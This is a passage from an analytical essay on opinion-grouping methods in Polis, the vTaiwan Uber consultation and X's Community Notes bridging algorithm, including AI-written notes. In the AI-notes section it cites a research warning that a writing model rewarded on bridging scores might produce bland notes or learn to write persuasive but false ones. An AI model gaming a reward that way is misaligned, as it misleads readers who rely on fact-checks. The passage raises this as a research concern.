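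This could make some minorities harder to find. If the first ten voters happen to reject a minority's statement, few others will see it. Polis will then fill most of the statement's column with the average, so it will have little effect on the map. The people who would have agreed with it may never appear as a group. The extremity factor counteracts this by giving more exposure to statements that separate people, but it would have to be very large to make up for a ratio of 121.

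Nobody has measured how much this matters in practice. In Gelauff's data, 81.7% of statements with at least ten votes from other people had more agreement than disagreement. The routing may have contributed, but participants may also prefer to write statements that most people would accept. Polis gave all statements equal priority until January 2018, and a bug had the same effect between March 2025 and July 2026. Gelauff suggests comparing conversations from those periods with the rest to measure the routing's effect, if researchers can establish which rules each conversation used.

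While participants vote, conveners can show them a map of the opinion groups and their own position, a simpler summary of the results, or nothing. Small and colleagues hoped that seeing both the groups and their common ground would help people make progress on deadlocked issues. But someone who sees that they belong to a group may start to vote more like its other members, in which case the map would help create the division it displays. The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* says that observers have "reasonably asked" whether Polis surveys opinion or develops consensus. When Small and colleagues published in 2021, no study had tested how each type of display affects voting.

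### Objections to the clustering

Grossi criticises the mathematics of Polis rather than the way people use it. Polis applies standard methods for summarising data, and Grossi asks whether the goals of those methods suit a democratic process.

The objection that principal component analysis isn't designed for yes-or-no data matters because the method treats votes as quantities, with a pass exactly halfway between agreeing and disagreeing. But someone who passes because they don't understand a statement isn't necessarily halfway between them. The method also chooses the two axes that lose the least information in total, regardless of whose opinions get lost. If a small group differs from everyone else mainly on an issue that neither axis reflects, its members will be scattered across the map, and k-means can't group them together. Grossi suggests looking for methods that limit information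 loss and guarantee some form of fair representation.

Grossi also objects that k-means can place some individuals badly, because it minimises only the total squared distance between people and the centres of their groups. Suppose 100 residents differ on only one axis, with 60 at position 0, 36 at position 4 and 4 at position 10. A single cut along the axis can divide them into two groups in two ways:

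| Groups | Centres | Sum of squared distances | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people at 0; 40 people at 4 and 10 | 0 and 4.6 | 129.6 | 5.4 |
| 96 people at 0 and 4; 4 people at 10 | 1.5 and 10 | 360 | 2.5 |

K-means selects the first division because its sum is lower. This puts the four people at position 10 in a group whose centre is 5.4 away from them, while everyone else is within 0.6 of their own group's centre. The statements used to describe this group in a report would mostly reflect its other 36 members. A method that minimised the largest distance would select the second division, which gives the four people their own group but merges two large groups with clearly different opinions.

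Someone who wants a rough picture of the main camps would probably choose the first division, and someone worried about overlooking a minority might choose the second. Grossi argues that Polis makes this choice through a standard formula, without a democratic argument for it. Researchers have developed fairer clustering methods, and Gelauff cites a randomised trial in which participants felt better represented by another method's summary than by Polis's. Grossi doesn't test how often k-means misplaces people in real conversations, so the size of the problem is unclear.

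The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, doesn't claim that its groups are the only correct ones. It describes k-means as very old, simple and limited in the patterns it can find, but relatively predictable and easy to interpret. It is testing other methods for analysing finished conversations, but says it is unlikely to adopt one for the live system without carefully considering the trade-offs.

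This is a reasonable defence of using k-means during a conversation, when the groups have to update quickly and participants need to understand them. It is weaker for the final report, because speed no longer matters once voting has ended, and the convener could compare several methods and numbers of groups. Gelauff recommends that conveners do their own analysis at this stage and state what they want to learn from it.

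Conveners already have software for trying other grouping methods. Polis Community's *API Reference* documents Red Dwarf, a version of Polis's calculations in which principal component analysis and k-means are defaults that can be changed. According to Gelauff, two related platforms, Agora and Voxit, now use it to compute their opinion groups. But a convener who can try several methods after seeing the votes can also pick the grouping that best suits their own position. It would be safer to announce the method before voting begins and also publish the results of the alternatives.

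## vTaiwan: how the Uber consultation was divided into groups

The best-known use of Polis is a 2015 consultation on how Taiwan should regulate Uber. Journalists and researchers often cite it as evidence that software can help a divided public agree. The consultation was part of vTaiwan, a process for consulting the public on national laws, mostly about digital issues. Volunteers from g0v, a community of civic-minded programmers, built vTaiwan with the government after the Sunflower Movement of 2014, when protesters occupied parliament over a trade agreement with China. One of the volunteers, Audrey Tang, moderated the Uber consultation and later became Taiwan's digital minister.

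vTaiwan normally drew its legitimacy from getting all the affected parties to agree in a working group. Tang said in a talk that this process didn't work for Uber. The organisers opened a Polis conversation to the public instead, and voting ran from 15 July to 14 August.

### Who wrote the statements

According to Small and colleagues, the organisers invited groups of taxi drivers and Uber drivers, and used Facebook posts and advertisements to reach people of both genders across the country. Close to 2,000 people took part, and 1,238 remained after Polis dropped those who cast fewer than seven votes.

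On the original consultation page, *UberX 自用車載客*, people responded to the question of whether UberX needs to follow the same laws as taxis and car rental companies. This is a yes-or-no question, but participants could write any statement they liked. A note on the page says the system is for finding the different groups and the opinions they share, not for counting heads.

In an interview (Tseng and Tang, 2018), Tang says opening statements usually consist of three about the participants themselves, three positions and three wishes. Tang asked the affected parties what they most wanted to put in. Moats and Tseng later obtained daily data from the consultation, and the appendix to *Sorting a Public?* shows who posted each statement and when. Of the 22 statements available on the first day of voting, 19 came from the moderator's account. The last four, posted within 20 seconds of each other,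 all criticised Uber or called for it to register as a transport business.

The appendix lists 145 statements, of which 80 stayed in the consultation. The moderator's account posted 44 of those 80, many of them rewordings of participants' statements that the moderator had removed. Tang mainly wanted to avoid duplicates, and long posts with several opinions don't work well in Polis. Still, most of the statements on this list that shaped the groups were not in a participant's own words.

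### From four groups to an agenda

Tang described the groups in a 2016 blog post, which Nishio excerpts in *from vTaiwan How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*. Polis sorted participants into four groups in the first few days, and these quickly merged into two. Group 1, with 45% of participants, wanted Taipei to cancel Uber's company registration (75% agreement). Group 2 preferred Uber to a taxi when they weren't in a hurry (77%).

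A week later, Group 1 had apparently toned down its demand. It now stated that the transport ministry was responsible for acting against unlicensed vehicles, and 87% agreed. Group 2, which grew from 54% to 56% of participants, praised Uber for freeing drivers from having to join a taxi fleet (93% agreed). Then a participant proposed that the government use the occasion to make the taxi industry improve, so that drivers and riders would enjoy service as good as Uber's. The proposal had 95% support across all groups.

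The first statements with broad support were very general, such as that passenger safety matters most. More specific ones followed, and those with over 80% agreement became the agenda for a meeting, according to Tang. They included proposals to tax Uber, make it register and display its registration, and let taxi drivers join several platforms. Only one of the opening statements, about accident insurance, made the final consensus list. The top two statements on that list had 97% and 96% agreement.

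Tang took the results into talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts. MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) reports that seven statements won almost universal approval and that the government adopted regulations along those lines. The government had promised either to act on the consensus or to explain point by point why it couldn't, but it had no legal duty to accept the results. Tang later said that UberX hadn't yet met the conditions on tax, registration and insurance. By Tang's account, Uber eventually operated in Taiwan as a registered taxi fleet, and taxis no longer had to be yellow and could charge more when demand was high.

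### Where the accounts disagree

The appendix contradicts one part of this story. The milder statement, about the transport ministry, closely matches one the moderator posted on 30 June, before voting opened, while the harsher one, about Uber's registration, dates from 16 July. Group 1 therefore doesn't seem to have softened its demand by writing a new statement. Polis showed a different existing statement as typical of the group, which can happen just because different people join.

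Many people joined the consultation, but the early groups contained few people. This can be seen in the labels on Moats and Tseng's graphs, which show the participants and statements for each of the first three days.

| Date | Statements posted so far | Participants in the graph | Opinion groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July | 22 | 32 | 4 |
| 16 July | 36 | 43 | 3 |
| 17 July | 40 | 114 | 2 |

The four groups together contained about 32 people, including the moderator. About nine in ten of the 1,238 people in the final analysis joined after the four groups had become two. The change between 15 and 17 July was therefore not four camps of the Taiwanese public coming together.

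Tang has also said that the change took about a week. The difference may arise because a data scientist from Polis recomputed the daily groups for Moats and Tseng, and recomputed groups often differ from those Polis displayed at the time.

Miller's 2019 BBC article, *Crossing Divides*, describes the four groups differently, with taxi drivers, Uber drivers, Uber passengers and other passengers at the four corners of the map. Those are categories of stakeholders, whereas Polis computes its groups only from votes. The evidence suggests that the two didn't coincide. The organisers didn't ask for people's age, gender or other personal details. The opening statements included "I am a Taxi driver" and "I am a Uber driver", but few people had agreed with either by 15 July, and the moderator later removed both. Miller also writes that Polis made divisive statements invisible. In 2015, however, Polis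 tried to show every statement about equally often, as Tang's interview confirms.

The accounts of the groups' sizes are easier to reconcile. MIT Technology Review reports that the anti-Uber group was about twice as large as the other within a few days, whereas Tang's blog post puts it at 45%. Moats and Tseng found more people in the anti-Uber group on 17 July and more in the pro-Uber group at the end, so both figures could be right for different dates. The published graphs don't confirm the exact ratio, however. For the consultation as a whole, the evidence best fits a modest pro-Uber majority among participants. That majority is weak evidence of how many Taiwanese supported Uber.

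### Were there really two camps?

Moats and Tseng wanted to know whether the division into two groups was justified. They drew graphs with a point for each participant and each statement, and a line wherever a participant agreed with a statement. A layout algorithm pulls connected points together, so people who agreed with the same statements end up close to each other. They then coloured each participant by Polis group and read the statements that linked people of different colours.

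Moats and Tseng found that the boundary between the "pro-Uber" and "anti-Uber" groups was blurred. Many people in the "anti-Uber" group agreed that Uber was cheap and innovative or that it offered flexible work, and many in the "pro-Uber" group wanted insurance and compliance with local rules. Moats and Tseng suggest that the "anti-Uber" group was really against legalising Uber in its current form. Some statements fitted neither side, such as a proposal that Uber should offer carpooling. Others were attempts to change the question, such as the claim that Uber was an IT company and not a taxi company.

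The statements became more plainly for or against Uber shortly after the algorithm had settled on two groups, which also doesn't fit the usual account. Showing participants two groups may have encouraged them to take sides, but Moats and Tseng accept that the votes may already have been moving toward that split. With a single consultation and no comparison group, nobody can separate the two explanations.

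One statement shows how hard the votes are to interpret. On 16 July, several participants wrote long, angry posts about the government's failure to stop Uber. The moderator replaced them with a shorter statement that the government should suspend Uber's business and that citizens didn't need to give their opinions. The anti-Uber group liked it at first, but by the end it had more disagreement than any other statement. Tang describes a similar statement, about not arguing with criminals, which started with 70% agreement and lost support over the following weeks. Tang treats this as a sign that people became willing to talk. But the moderator's statement combined two opinions, so someone who wanted Uber suspended and also valued the consultation had reason to reject it. Agreement can also fall because newcomers disagree, without anyone changing their mind.

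Moats and Tseng point out a weakness in their own study, which is that their graphs leave out disagreement. The split between the groups may lie mainly in what people rejected. Two people who both want insurance are neighbours in such a graph even if one voted against every statement in Uber's favour. The votes also contain a clear main division. Small and colleagues report that the first axis of the Polis map, from pro-Uber to anti-Uber, captured 22% of the variance in votes, compared with 6.2% for the second.

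"For or against Uber" was probably the largest disagreement, but people were spread along it without an obvious gap, so any division into two groups separates some people with similar views. In a student reanalysis, *How Consensus can be Involved through Innovating Voting Mechanism?*, Chuang and Zhou (2022) chose two groups by looking at their own map, so their result doesn't settle whether two was the right number. Moats and Tseng raise the possibility of always showing at least three groups. That might leave more room for intermediate positions, but someone would have to fix that number in advance.

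### Five groups among 104 people

vTaiwan has continued on a smaller scale. In December 2024 it worked with the Taiwan Network Information Center, which co-hosted a discussion of what Taiwan should consider when regulating AI. The aim was to gather input for a proposed Basic Law on Artificial Intelligence. The online stage had 104 voters in five opinion groups, and 44 people took part in the workshop.

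The question was open-ended, unlike the one about Uber, and the workshop used the votes differently. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) describes a method called ReadTheRoom, which picks out divisive statements for people to discuss and then records how their positions shift along a scale. The agenda for the 2015 meeting instead came from statements that most people already agreed on.

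Small and colleagues say that Polis needs at least dozens of participants, so 104 is enough to run it, but five equal groups would have only about 21 members each. Suppose each group is a random sample from a larger population that shares an outlook and is evenly split on some statement. About 9% of the time, at least 14 of the 21 members will agree, and the group will seem to support the statement by at least two to one. With five such groups, the chance that this happens in at least one is about 39%. Unequal groups or missing votes would make the smallest groups even less reliable. Five is also the largest number of groups Polis reports, so six might have fitted better.

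If the workshop's participants were split evenly among the five groups, each group would have about nine people. That's enough to ensure that a discussion includes people who voted differently, and a mistake in the grouping would do little harm. Yang and Bachmann acknowledge this kind of trade-off in their other case, a citizens' committee that funds culture in the Swiss city of Winterthur. They cut its opinion map into pizza slices because that gave discussion groups of equal size and was easy to explain, even though it wasn't the best clustering mathematically. But the votes of 104 self-selected people can't show that Taiwan has five camps on AI, or that a statement popular in all five has the country's support.

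### Agreement across which divides?

In the Uber consultation, people who voted in opposite ways about the company agreed that drivers should carry insurance, a demand the government could act on. A for-or-against poll on Uber would not have shown this agreement.

This may not have been agreement between the people in conflict. If 80% of voters agree with a statement, any group with less than 20% of the voters could be unanimously against it, and any group with less than 40% could have a majority against it. Tang's cut-off of 80% guarantees a majority in groups of 56% and 44% if both groups vote at the same rate. But it doesn't rule out a majority of taxi drivers being against a statement unless they were at least 40% of the voters, and the published accounts don't give their share. A statement with 95% support among 1,238 voters could still have 61 people against it, all of them taxi drivers.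 Small and colleagues write that "even the taxi drivers" saw Uber's arrival as an opportunity to improve transport, but they don't report the drivers' votes separately.

People can also agree on a statement because it avoids what divides them. Both groups supported fair regulation but disagreed about whether Uber was already regulated enough. Small and colleagues rightly see this as evidence that open-ended consultations capture subtleties, but the agreement on "fair" left that dispute unresolved. MIT Technology Review describes a clearer case from Join, a government platform that also uses Polis. Participants were divided over whether to cane people for drunk driving and other crimes, and the proposals they agreed on were about prevention, such as alcohol locks in cars. Those may well be better policies, but agreement on them doesn't show that the camps had come to agree about caning.

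Tang's stopping rule made some consensus likely. A conversation counted as a success if it produced more than about three statements with high enough support in every group, and otherwise the organisers might let it run longer. Even a bitterly divided public will probably agree on a few statements out of a hundred or so.

vTaiwan's defenders can fairly reply that Polis only set the agenda, and that the affected parties then met face to face. Those meetings were a better test of agreement between Uber and the taxi industry than the opinion groups were. The conflict continued after them, since UberX was slow to meet the conditions that participants had agreed on.

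Consensus on a statement across computed groups shows that people who voted differently on other statements voted the same way on that one. To show that opposing sides such as taxi drivers and Uber drivers also agree, organisers need to know which side each voter belongs to and report each side's votes separately. The two statements the moderator removed could have made that possible.

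## Community Notes: a line of disagreement instead of groups

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), looks for agreement between people who usually disagree, but it doesn't divide them into groups as Polis does. Contributors rate one another's notes on misleading posts as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and an algorithm uses the ratings to place every rater on a line. X shows a note to all its users if the algorithm finds that the note appeals to raters wherever they are on that line.

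Twitter launched the system in the United States in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. An early version recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful", so a side with enough raters could publish a note that everyone else rejected. Twitter switched to the current approach on 28 February 2022, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026). Meta has since adopted the same principle. A note appears only after people who disagreed in earlier ratings agree that it is helpful, according to Meta's *Community Notes*.

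### How the score works

The algorithm predicts each rating with the equation from Wojcik and colleagues:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, and i_u is the individual rater's tendency to do so. f_u is the rater's position on the line, and f_n is the note's. Whether a note is published depends mainly on its intercept, i_n, the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain.

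Suppose a post claims that car-free streets have slowed down ambulances, and the 100 residents rate three notes about it. To keep the arithmetic simple, put all 60 supporters of car-free streets at −1 and all 40 opponents at +1, and let μ = 0.5 and i_u = 0 for everyone. (The real algorithm estimates all these values from the ratings.) Note X calls the post propaganda from the car lobby. Every supporter rates it helpful and every opponent rates it not helpful, so the predictions are exact if

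0.5 + i_n − f_n = 1 (supporters)

0.5 + i_n + f_n = 0 (opponents)

Adding the equations gives i_n = 0, so f_n = −0.5. In the model, viewpoint accounts for all of X's support. Note Y lists ambulance response times before and after the closures, and 95% of each side finds it helpful. Note Z gives the same figures but adds a jab at drivers.

| Note | Supporters who find it helpful | Opponents who find it helpful | All residents | i_n | f_n |
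|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0 | −0.5 |
| Y | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.45 | 0 |
| Z | 100% | 60% | 84% | 0.30 | −0.2 |

Bertani and colleagues give the publication threshold as i_n = 0.40, so only Y would appear. Z would also have appeared under the old 84% rule.

In this example, i_n is the average of the two sides' approval rates minus 0.5, so the size of each side doesn't affect it. If 90 residents supported car-free streets and 10 opposed them, 90% of the ratings for X would be "helpful", but its intercept would still be 0. Strong approval on one side can partly make up for weaker approval on the other, since rates of 100% and 80% give the same intercept as 90% and 90%.

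If only supporters have rated a note, and all of them found it helpful, the data fit i_n = 0.5 with f_n = 0 just as well as i_n = 0 with f_n = −0.5. The algorithm chooses between such fits by penalizing large values, five times as heavily for intercepts (0.15 × i_n²) as for positions (0.03 × f_n²). *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) uses these settings in its rebuild of the basic model from X's published code. The total penalty is smallest at about i_n = 0.08 and f_n = −0.42, so the model attributes five-sixths of the approval to viewpoint. If the opponents then also rate the note helpful, i_n rises to almost 0.5.

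The deployed system has several versions of this model, called scorers. *Community Notes* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) describes a Core model for places where the programme is well established, two Expansion models for newer ones, a Group model for communities that don't speak English, and a model for preset topics. The platform also applies other checks, such as requiring f_n to be between −0.5 and 0.5, which would rule out note X a second time. According to Andreou and Sirivianos, every scorer still represents a viewpoint as a single number.

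### What a line changes

Researchers call this approach bridging-based ranking. An early definition, quoted by Wojcik and colleagues, says it rewards behaviour that leads to "positive interactions across diverse audiences". *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) extended the idea to recommender systems and governance. A film site might use the same equation to recommend films close to a viewer's taste, whereas Community Notes uses it to remove the effect of taste from the score.

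A line avoids some of the problems with opinion groups. Nobody has to choose how many groups there are, and two residents at −0.05 and +0.05 count as nearly identical, even though a boundary at zero would put them in different groups. A line also has no group boundaries, which in Polis can change the group-informed consensus when they move.

However, someone has to choose the number of axes instead. X uses one "to avoid overfitting", according to Andreou and Sirivianos, and expects to add more as its data grow. In the basic model, a note that only moderates have rated can also score well without support from either end of the line. A rater at exactly 0 gives the model no information about f_n, so their approval counts entirely towards i_n.

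Whether the line contains two camps depends on which raters are included. Andreou and Sirivianos used a coefficient that indicates two peaks when it exceeds 0.555. The coefficient was 0.378 for all raters but 0.597 for those with at least 50 ratings. The penalty pulls people with few ratings towards the centre, so they look like moderates whatever their opinions.

Researchers often divide the line back into groups to make results easier to read, which means someone has to choose the boundaries. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) follows a Community Notes convention that counts raters below −0.15 as left-leaning, those above 0.15 as right-leaning and everyone in between as neutral.

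### What the line measures in different countries

The algorithm receives only ratings, so interpreting its axis requires outside evidence. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, compared the axis with political positions in 13 countries. They estimated the positions of X accounts from the members of parliament each account followed, and used an expert survey of parties to interpret those positions. They then checked whether the politics of a post's author predicted which side of zero the post's notes were on.

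In the United States, 95.0% of the notes on posts by Republican members of Congress were on one side of the axis, and 94.6% of those on posts by Democrats were on the other. Across the 13 countries, the main political division predicted which side a note was on with an average accuracy of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranging from 0.73 in Israel to 0.85 in Poland. The axis was close to a left-right divide in most places, but in Japan and Brazil it also partly reflected hostility to elites and institutions. "People who usually disagree" can therefore mean somewhat different things in different countries.

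Because the axis captures the main political conflict, notes about that conflict rarely get published. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about four elections with all notes from the same weeks:

| Election | Election notes published | All notes published |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

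By comparison, 39% of notes about scams and impersonation were published.

Some of the unpublished election notes may have been wrong or partisan, so the low rates alone don't show that the system fails. But the algorithm has no separate measure of accuracy, so it treats a true note that one side dislikes the same as a false one. Stewart and colleagues cite a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation failed to get enough agreement. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that platforms should be careful about replacing professional fact-checkers with such systems.

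### Is one axis enough?

Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether raters' disagreements fit on one line. Their main dataset, from X's public release of 14 June 2026, has 212.9 million ratings that 1.07 million people gave to 2.33 million notes. They fitted the model with different numbers of axes, each time setting aside 2% of the ratings and measuring how well the model predicted them. A second axis should improve these predictions only if it captures real disagreement rather than noise in the training data.

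The full comparison uses 55.7 million ratings from July because X replaced the June release with a smaller one before the test with three axes was finished. The table shows the root mean squared error, a typical distance between predicted and actual ratings on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Number of axes | Error, June data | Error, July data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3759 | 0.3771 |
| 1 | 0.2936 | 0.3085 |
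| 2 | 0.2784 | 0.2899 |
| 3 | not completed | 0.2892 |

On the July data, the second axis reduced the error by 6.0%, and the third by another 0.3%. The improvement from the second was about a quarter of that from the first.

As a control, they randomly shuffled the rating values, so that everyone still rated the same notes but the ratings no longer reflected anyone's opinions. Two axes then predicted the held-out ratings no better than no axes at all, yet each still accounted for half the variance in the notes' positions. On the real June data, the split was 57.4% to 42.6%. The second axis's 42.6% is not strong evidence that the axis is real, because its share was even larger with shuffled ratings. Anyone who chooses the number of axes by their share of the variance could therefore include an axis that reflects only noise.

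A second axis might also just separate notes by topic. To rule this out, Andreou and Sirivianos removed the notes they had classified as about COVID or Ukraine and estimated each rater's position from eight other topics. They kept those positions fixed, used half of the ratings on each removed topic to place its notes, and predicted the other half.

| Topic | No axes | One axis | Two axes |
|---|---|---|---|
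| COVID and vaccines | 0.3835 | 0.3348 | 0.2705 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 0.3831 | 0.3517 | 0.2822 |

On both topics, the second axis reduced the error by more than the first did. Shuffling people's positions on the second axis removed the improvement. So how someone rates notes on other subjects, such as guns or climate, helps predict how they will rate notes on vaccines, beyond what the first axis predicts.

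They call the second axis "institutional trust" because notes about COVID and Ukraine are furthest from its centre, while notes about immigration, which divide left from right more than any other topic, are close to it. The name is an interpretation, and the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that a second dimension exists. Nobody asked the raters how much they trust institutions. The second axis in the transfer test correlated only weakly with the second axis in the main analysis (0.26), and about as weakly with the first. The test therefore shows that some second dimension carries over between topics, but not that it is this one. Part of the axis may also reflect region or language.

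### Notes that bridge one divide and split another

A single axis can miss other disagreements. Suppose that half the supporters and half the opponents of car-free streets distrust official statistics. A fourth note quotes the city's own figures on ambulances. Everyone who trusts official statistics finds it helpful, and nobody else does. A fifth note is so vague that half the residents in each group find it helpful, whatever their views on streets or statistics. Both notes have 50% approval on each side of the streets question, so a model with one axis gives each note i_n = 0 and f_n = 0. If the model has a second axis for trust, with trusting residents at +1, the fourth note gets a position of 0.5 on that axis, while the fifth stays at 0.

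Andreou and Sirivianos looked for notes like the fourth one in the real data. They took notes with at least 100 ratings, kept the fifth that divided raters least on the left–right axis, and sorted these by their distance from the centre of the second axis. X had published 71.5% of the notes closest to the centre and 11.7% of those furthest away. Without the 100-rating minimum, the figures were 45.8% and 2.7%, but part of that gap arose because notes far from the centre also attract fewer ratings.

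Adding a second axis would not get these notes published under the present rule. In the example, the fourth note's intercept is 0 with either one axis or two, because only half the residents like it. The real notes' intercepts were also low in both models, and some of those notes may be less helpful. But with the two-axis model, X could see that a low score comes from a specific disagreement and decide what to do about it.

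Andreou and Sirivianos leave that decision open. If X required agreement across both axes, even fewer notes would appear. If agreement across either axis were enough, X might publish more vaccine corrections that both left and right accept, but also notes that only people who distrust health agencies find helpful.

### Raters and the line affect each other

The most active raters strongly influence where the axes run. In the June data, the most active 1% of raters gave 23.1% of the ratings, and the top 10% gave 61.5%. These raters volunteered, so the main divide among them may differ from the main divide in their country.

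Some communities also have too few raters for the system to work well. In Greek script, 7.76% of notes were published, compared with 10.85% of all notes. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek figure rose to 11.68%. The shortage of raters seems to explain most of the gap, so recruiting more Greek speakers would probably help more than changing the algorithm.

The rule may also change how people rate. Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from the months before and after Twitter dropped the 84% rule. Raters' positions had two peaks in both periods, but the peaks were less pronounced after the change. In a separate analysis of who rated whom, a score for how cleanly contributors split into two opposing camps fell from 0.74 to 0.65, even though the share of negative interactions rose from 0.32 to 0.39.

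One explanation is that contributors adapted to the new incentives. A banner announced the change to them, and new contributors earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual outcome. If so, the ratings partly reflect what people expect others to accept, rather than only their own opinions. Another explanation is that many people with few ratings joined. The model places such people near the centre, which would also make the peaks less pronounced. But the result held among contributors active in both periods, which counts against this explanation. Other things on the platform also changed, and Bertani and colleagues don't claim to have shown causation.

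They also asked ten independent evaluators to judge 160 notes. The notes from after the change scored higher on average (28.8 compared with 15.5), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Raters could also distort the results deliberately by coordinating. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested the algorithm on simulated ratings and found that it suppressed a substantial share of helpful notes and was vulnerable to biased raters. Because the algorithm infers viewpoints from ratings, it can treat a coordinated pattern of ratings as a real viewpoint.

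### AI-written notes

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that write notes, but people still do all the rating. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the largest of these systems, the Community Writer, which their team at X built. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published notes.

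Bridging results influence this system at several stages:

- **Training.** One of its two writing models is a version of the chatbot Grok that the team trained on data about which notes people had found helpful.
- **Filtering.** Another customised model predicts whether raters will accept a draft, and the system discards drafts that seem unlikely to succeed.
- **Deletion.** Once a note has three ratings, a further model checks every minute whether it still has a good chance, and deletes it if not. This model uses counts of ratings from three sections of the line: negative, neutral and positive.
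- **Quotas.** X limits how many notes an AI writer can submit according to its hit rate, which is the number of notes rated helpful minus the number rated not helpful, divided by all its recent notes. A writer with 15 helpful notes, 5 unhelpful ones and 80 undecided has a hit rate of 10% and may submit 50 notes a day. At 20%, the limit is 500.

These measures save raters' time. The Community Writer's notes received only 22% of all ratings. But a system that learns from publication results will probably learn to avoid notes that divide people by their trust in institutions, since X rarely publishes them. The deletion model can't use its three counts to tell such a note from a generally poor one, because all three come from the same axis. It could delete some notes before enough people have rated them to show who supports them. People can still write these notes themselves, and in June 2026,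 30% of the posts with a published note had no AI-written proposals.

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose using the bridging score as a training signal. One model would predict how various kinds of users would rate a draft, and the writing model would be rewarded if those predictions gave the note a high intercept. They warn that a simple version would produce bland, "optimally inoffensive" notes, and that a model might learn to write persuasive notes that are false. They suggest also rewarding originality, which might make the notes more varied but wouldn't add a missing axis to the score.

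Li and Bakker used the line to judge AI-written notes rather than to train a writer. Between November 2025 and January 2026, their system published 1,614 notes on X, and they compared these with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts. The AI notes had a higher average share of helpful ratings among left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters. But in a statistical model that accounts for differences between notes and between raters, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher among neutral and left-leaning raters, on the scale from 0 to 1, and only 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones. In a version without the three groups, the published coefficients imply that the advantage disappears at about 0.55 on the right and −1 on the left, so "better across the spectrum" is fair for the three averages but not for every position on the line.

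The comparison also depends on who rated each note. X published 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones, but the AI notes usually appeared later and had fewer ratings, with a median of 22 compared with 51. The penalty on intercepts keeps scores low for notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had a higher average intercept than the human ones, 0.21 compared with 0.18.

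X has also tried having an AI system draft notes and then revise them using contributors' suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues analysed 19,146 of these notes in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). The suggestions made the notes more helpful, especially those that challenged a draft's main claim. X still published these notes less often than notes written by people or AI alone, mainly because few people took part.

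### Using a bridging score to evaluate a chatbot

An evaluator could apply the same method to chatbot answers by having people rate many of them, then ranking the answers by their intercepts. Unlike coverage, this would not require a list of viewpoints. But "approved across the divide" would refer only to the divides that the model includes.

Suppose 90% of the supporters and 90% of the opponents of car-free streets approve of an answer. The answer has an intercept of 0.40 and a position of 0, so it would just meet the Community Notes threshold. The ten residents who reject it could be the city's only wheelchair users, six of them supporters and four opponents. A model whose only axis is support for car-free streets would treat their ratings as random variation.

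The evaluator can check for missing axes by testing whether adding one improves predictions of held-out ratings, as Andreou and Sirivianos did. This works best for divisions that affect many ratings. An axis that separated ten wheelchair users from everyone else might barely change the average error, so the evaluator would also need to ask people who they are and report approval among the groups that the answer could harm.

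## Groups drawn by the participants themselves

When evaluators ask people which groups they belong to, they usually supply the list of answers. A resident can select "wheelchair user" only if the form includes it. A participant-defined partition can let people decide which groups to include.

Participants could do at least six things: write the statements, judge which ones are alike, choose their own group, name it, decide how many groups there are, and contest the result. Many methods that look participatory let them do only the first. On Polis, the 30 residents who want car-free streets with exemptions (P2) can submit a statement about exemptions, and everyone can vote on it. But if k-means groups them with the 30 who want clean air (P1), they have no way to object. By voting on each other's statements, participants share control of the data with the convener, but they don't control the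 boundaries. The same is true of the benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, although they describe it as participant-centred.

### Judging which opinions are alike

*Democratic classification of free-format survey responses with a network-based framework* (Kawamoto and Aoki, 2019) gives respondents more influence over the grouping. Each person answers an open question, reads a few randomly chosen answers from other people, and picks any that seem similar to their own. Each pick links two answers, and an algorithm then looks for groups of answers with many links between them.

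In a 2016 survey, 117 people were asked, "#NeverHillary or #NeverTrump?" Most were visitors to a university in Las Vegas around the time it hosted a presidential debate. The question offered two sides, but the answers formed three groups: supporters of Trump, supporters of Clinton, and people who wanted neither. In a second survey, of university graduates, one respondent linked a primary school janitor to a municipal officer rather than to a primary school teacher. Software that compared the words would probably have linked the janitor to the teacher instead.

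Kawamoto and Aoki call the result "democratic" because it reflects the respondents' judgments instead of a few analysts' decisions. That description is fair for the links, but an algorithm drew the boundaries. The researchers chose the number of groups and labelled them using keywords from typical answers, and nobody asked the people in the "neither" group whether they belonged together.

Free sorting would go further by letting each participant arrange all the statements into as many piles as they like and name the piles. One resident might make two piles, for and against car-free streets. Another might put "exempt disabled residents" with "protect local shops" because both are about who loses out. Both sorts are reasonable, so someone has to combine them. If a researcher counts how often each pair of statements shares a pile and clusters the counts, an algorithm again defines the final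 boundaries.

### Q methodology

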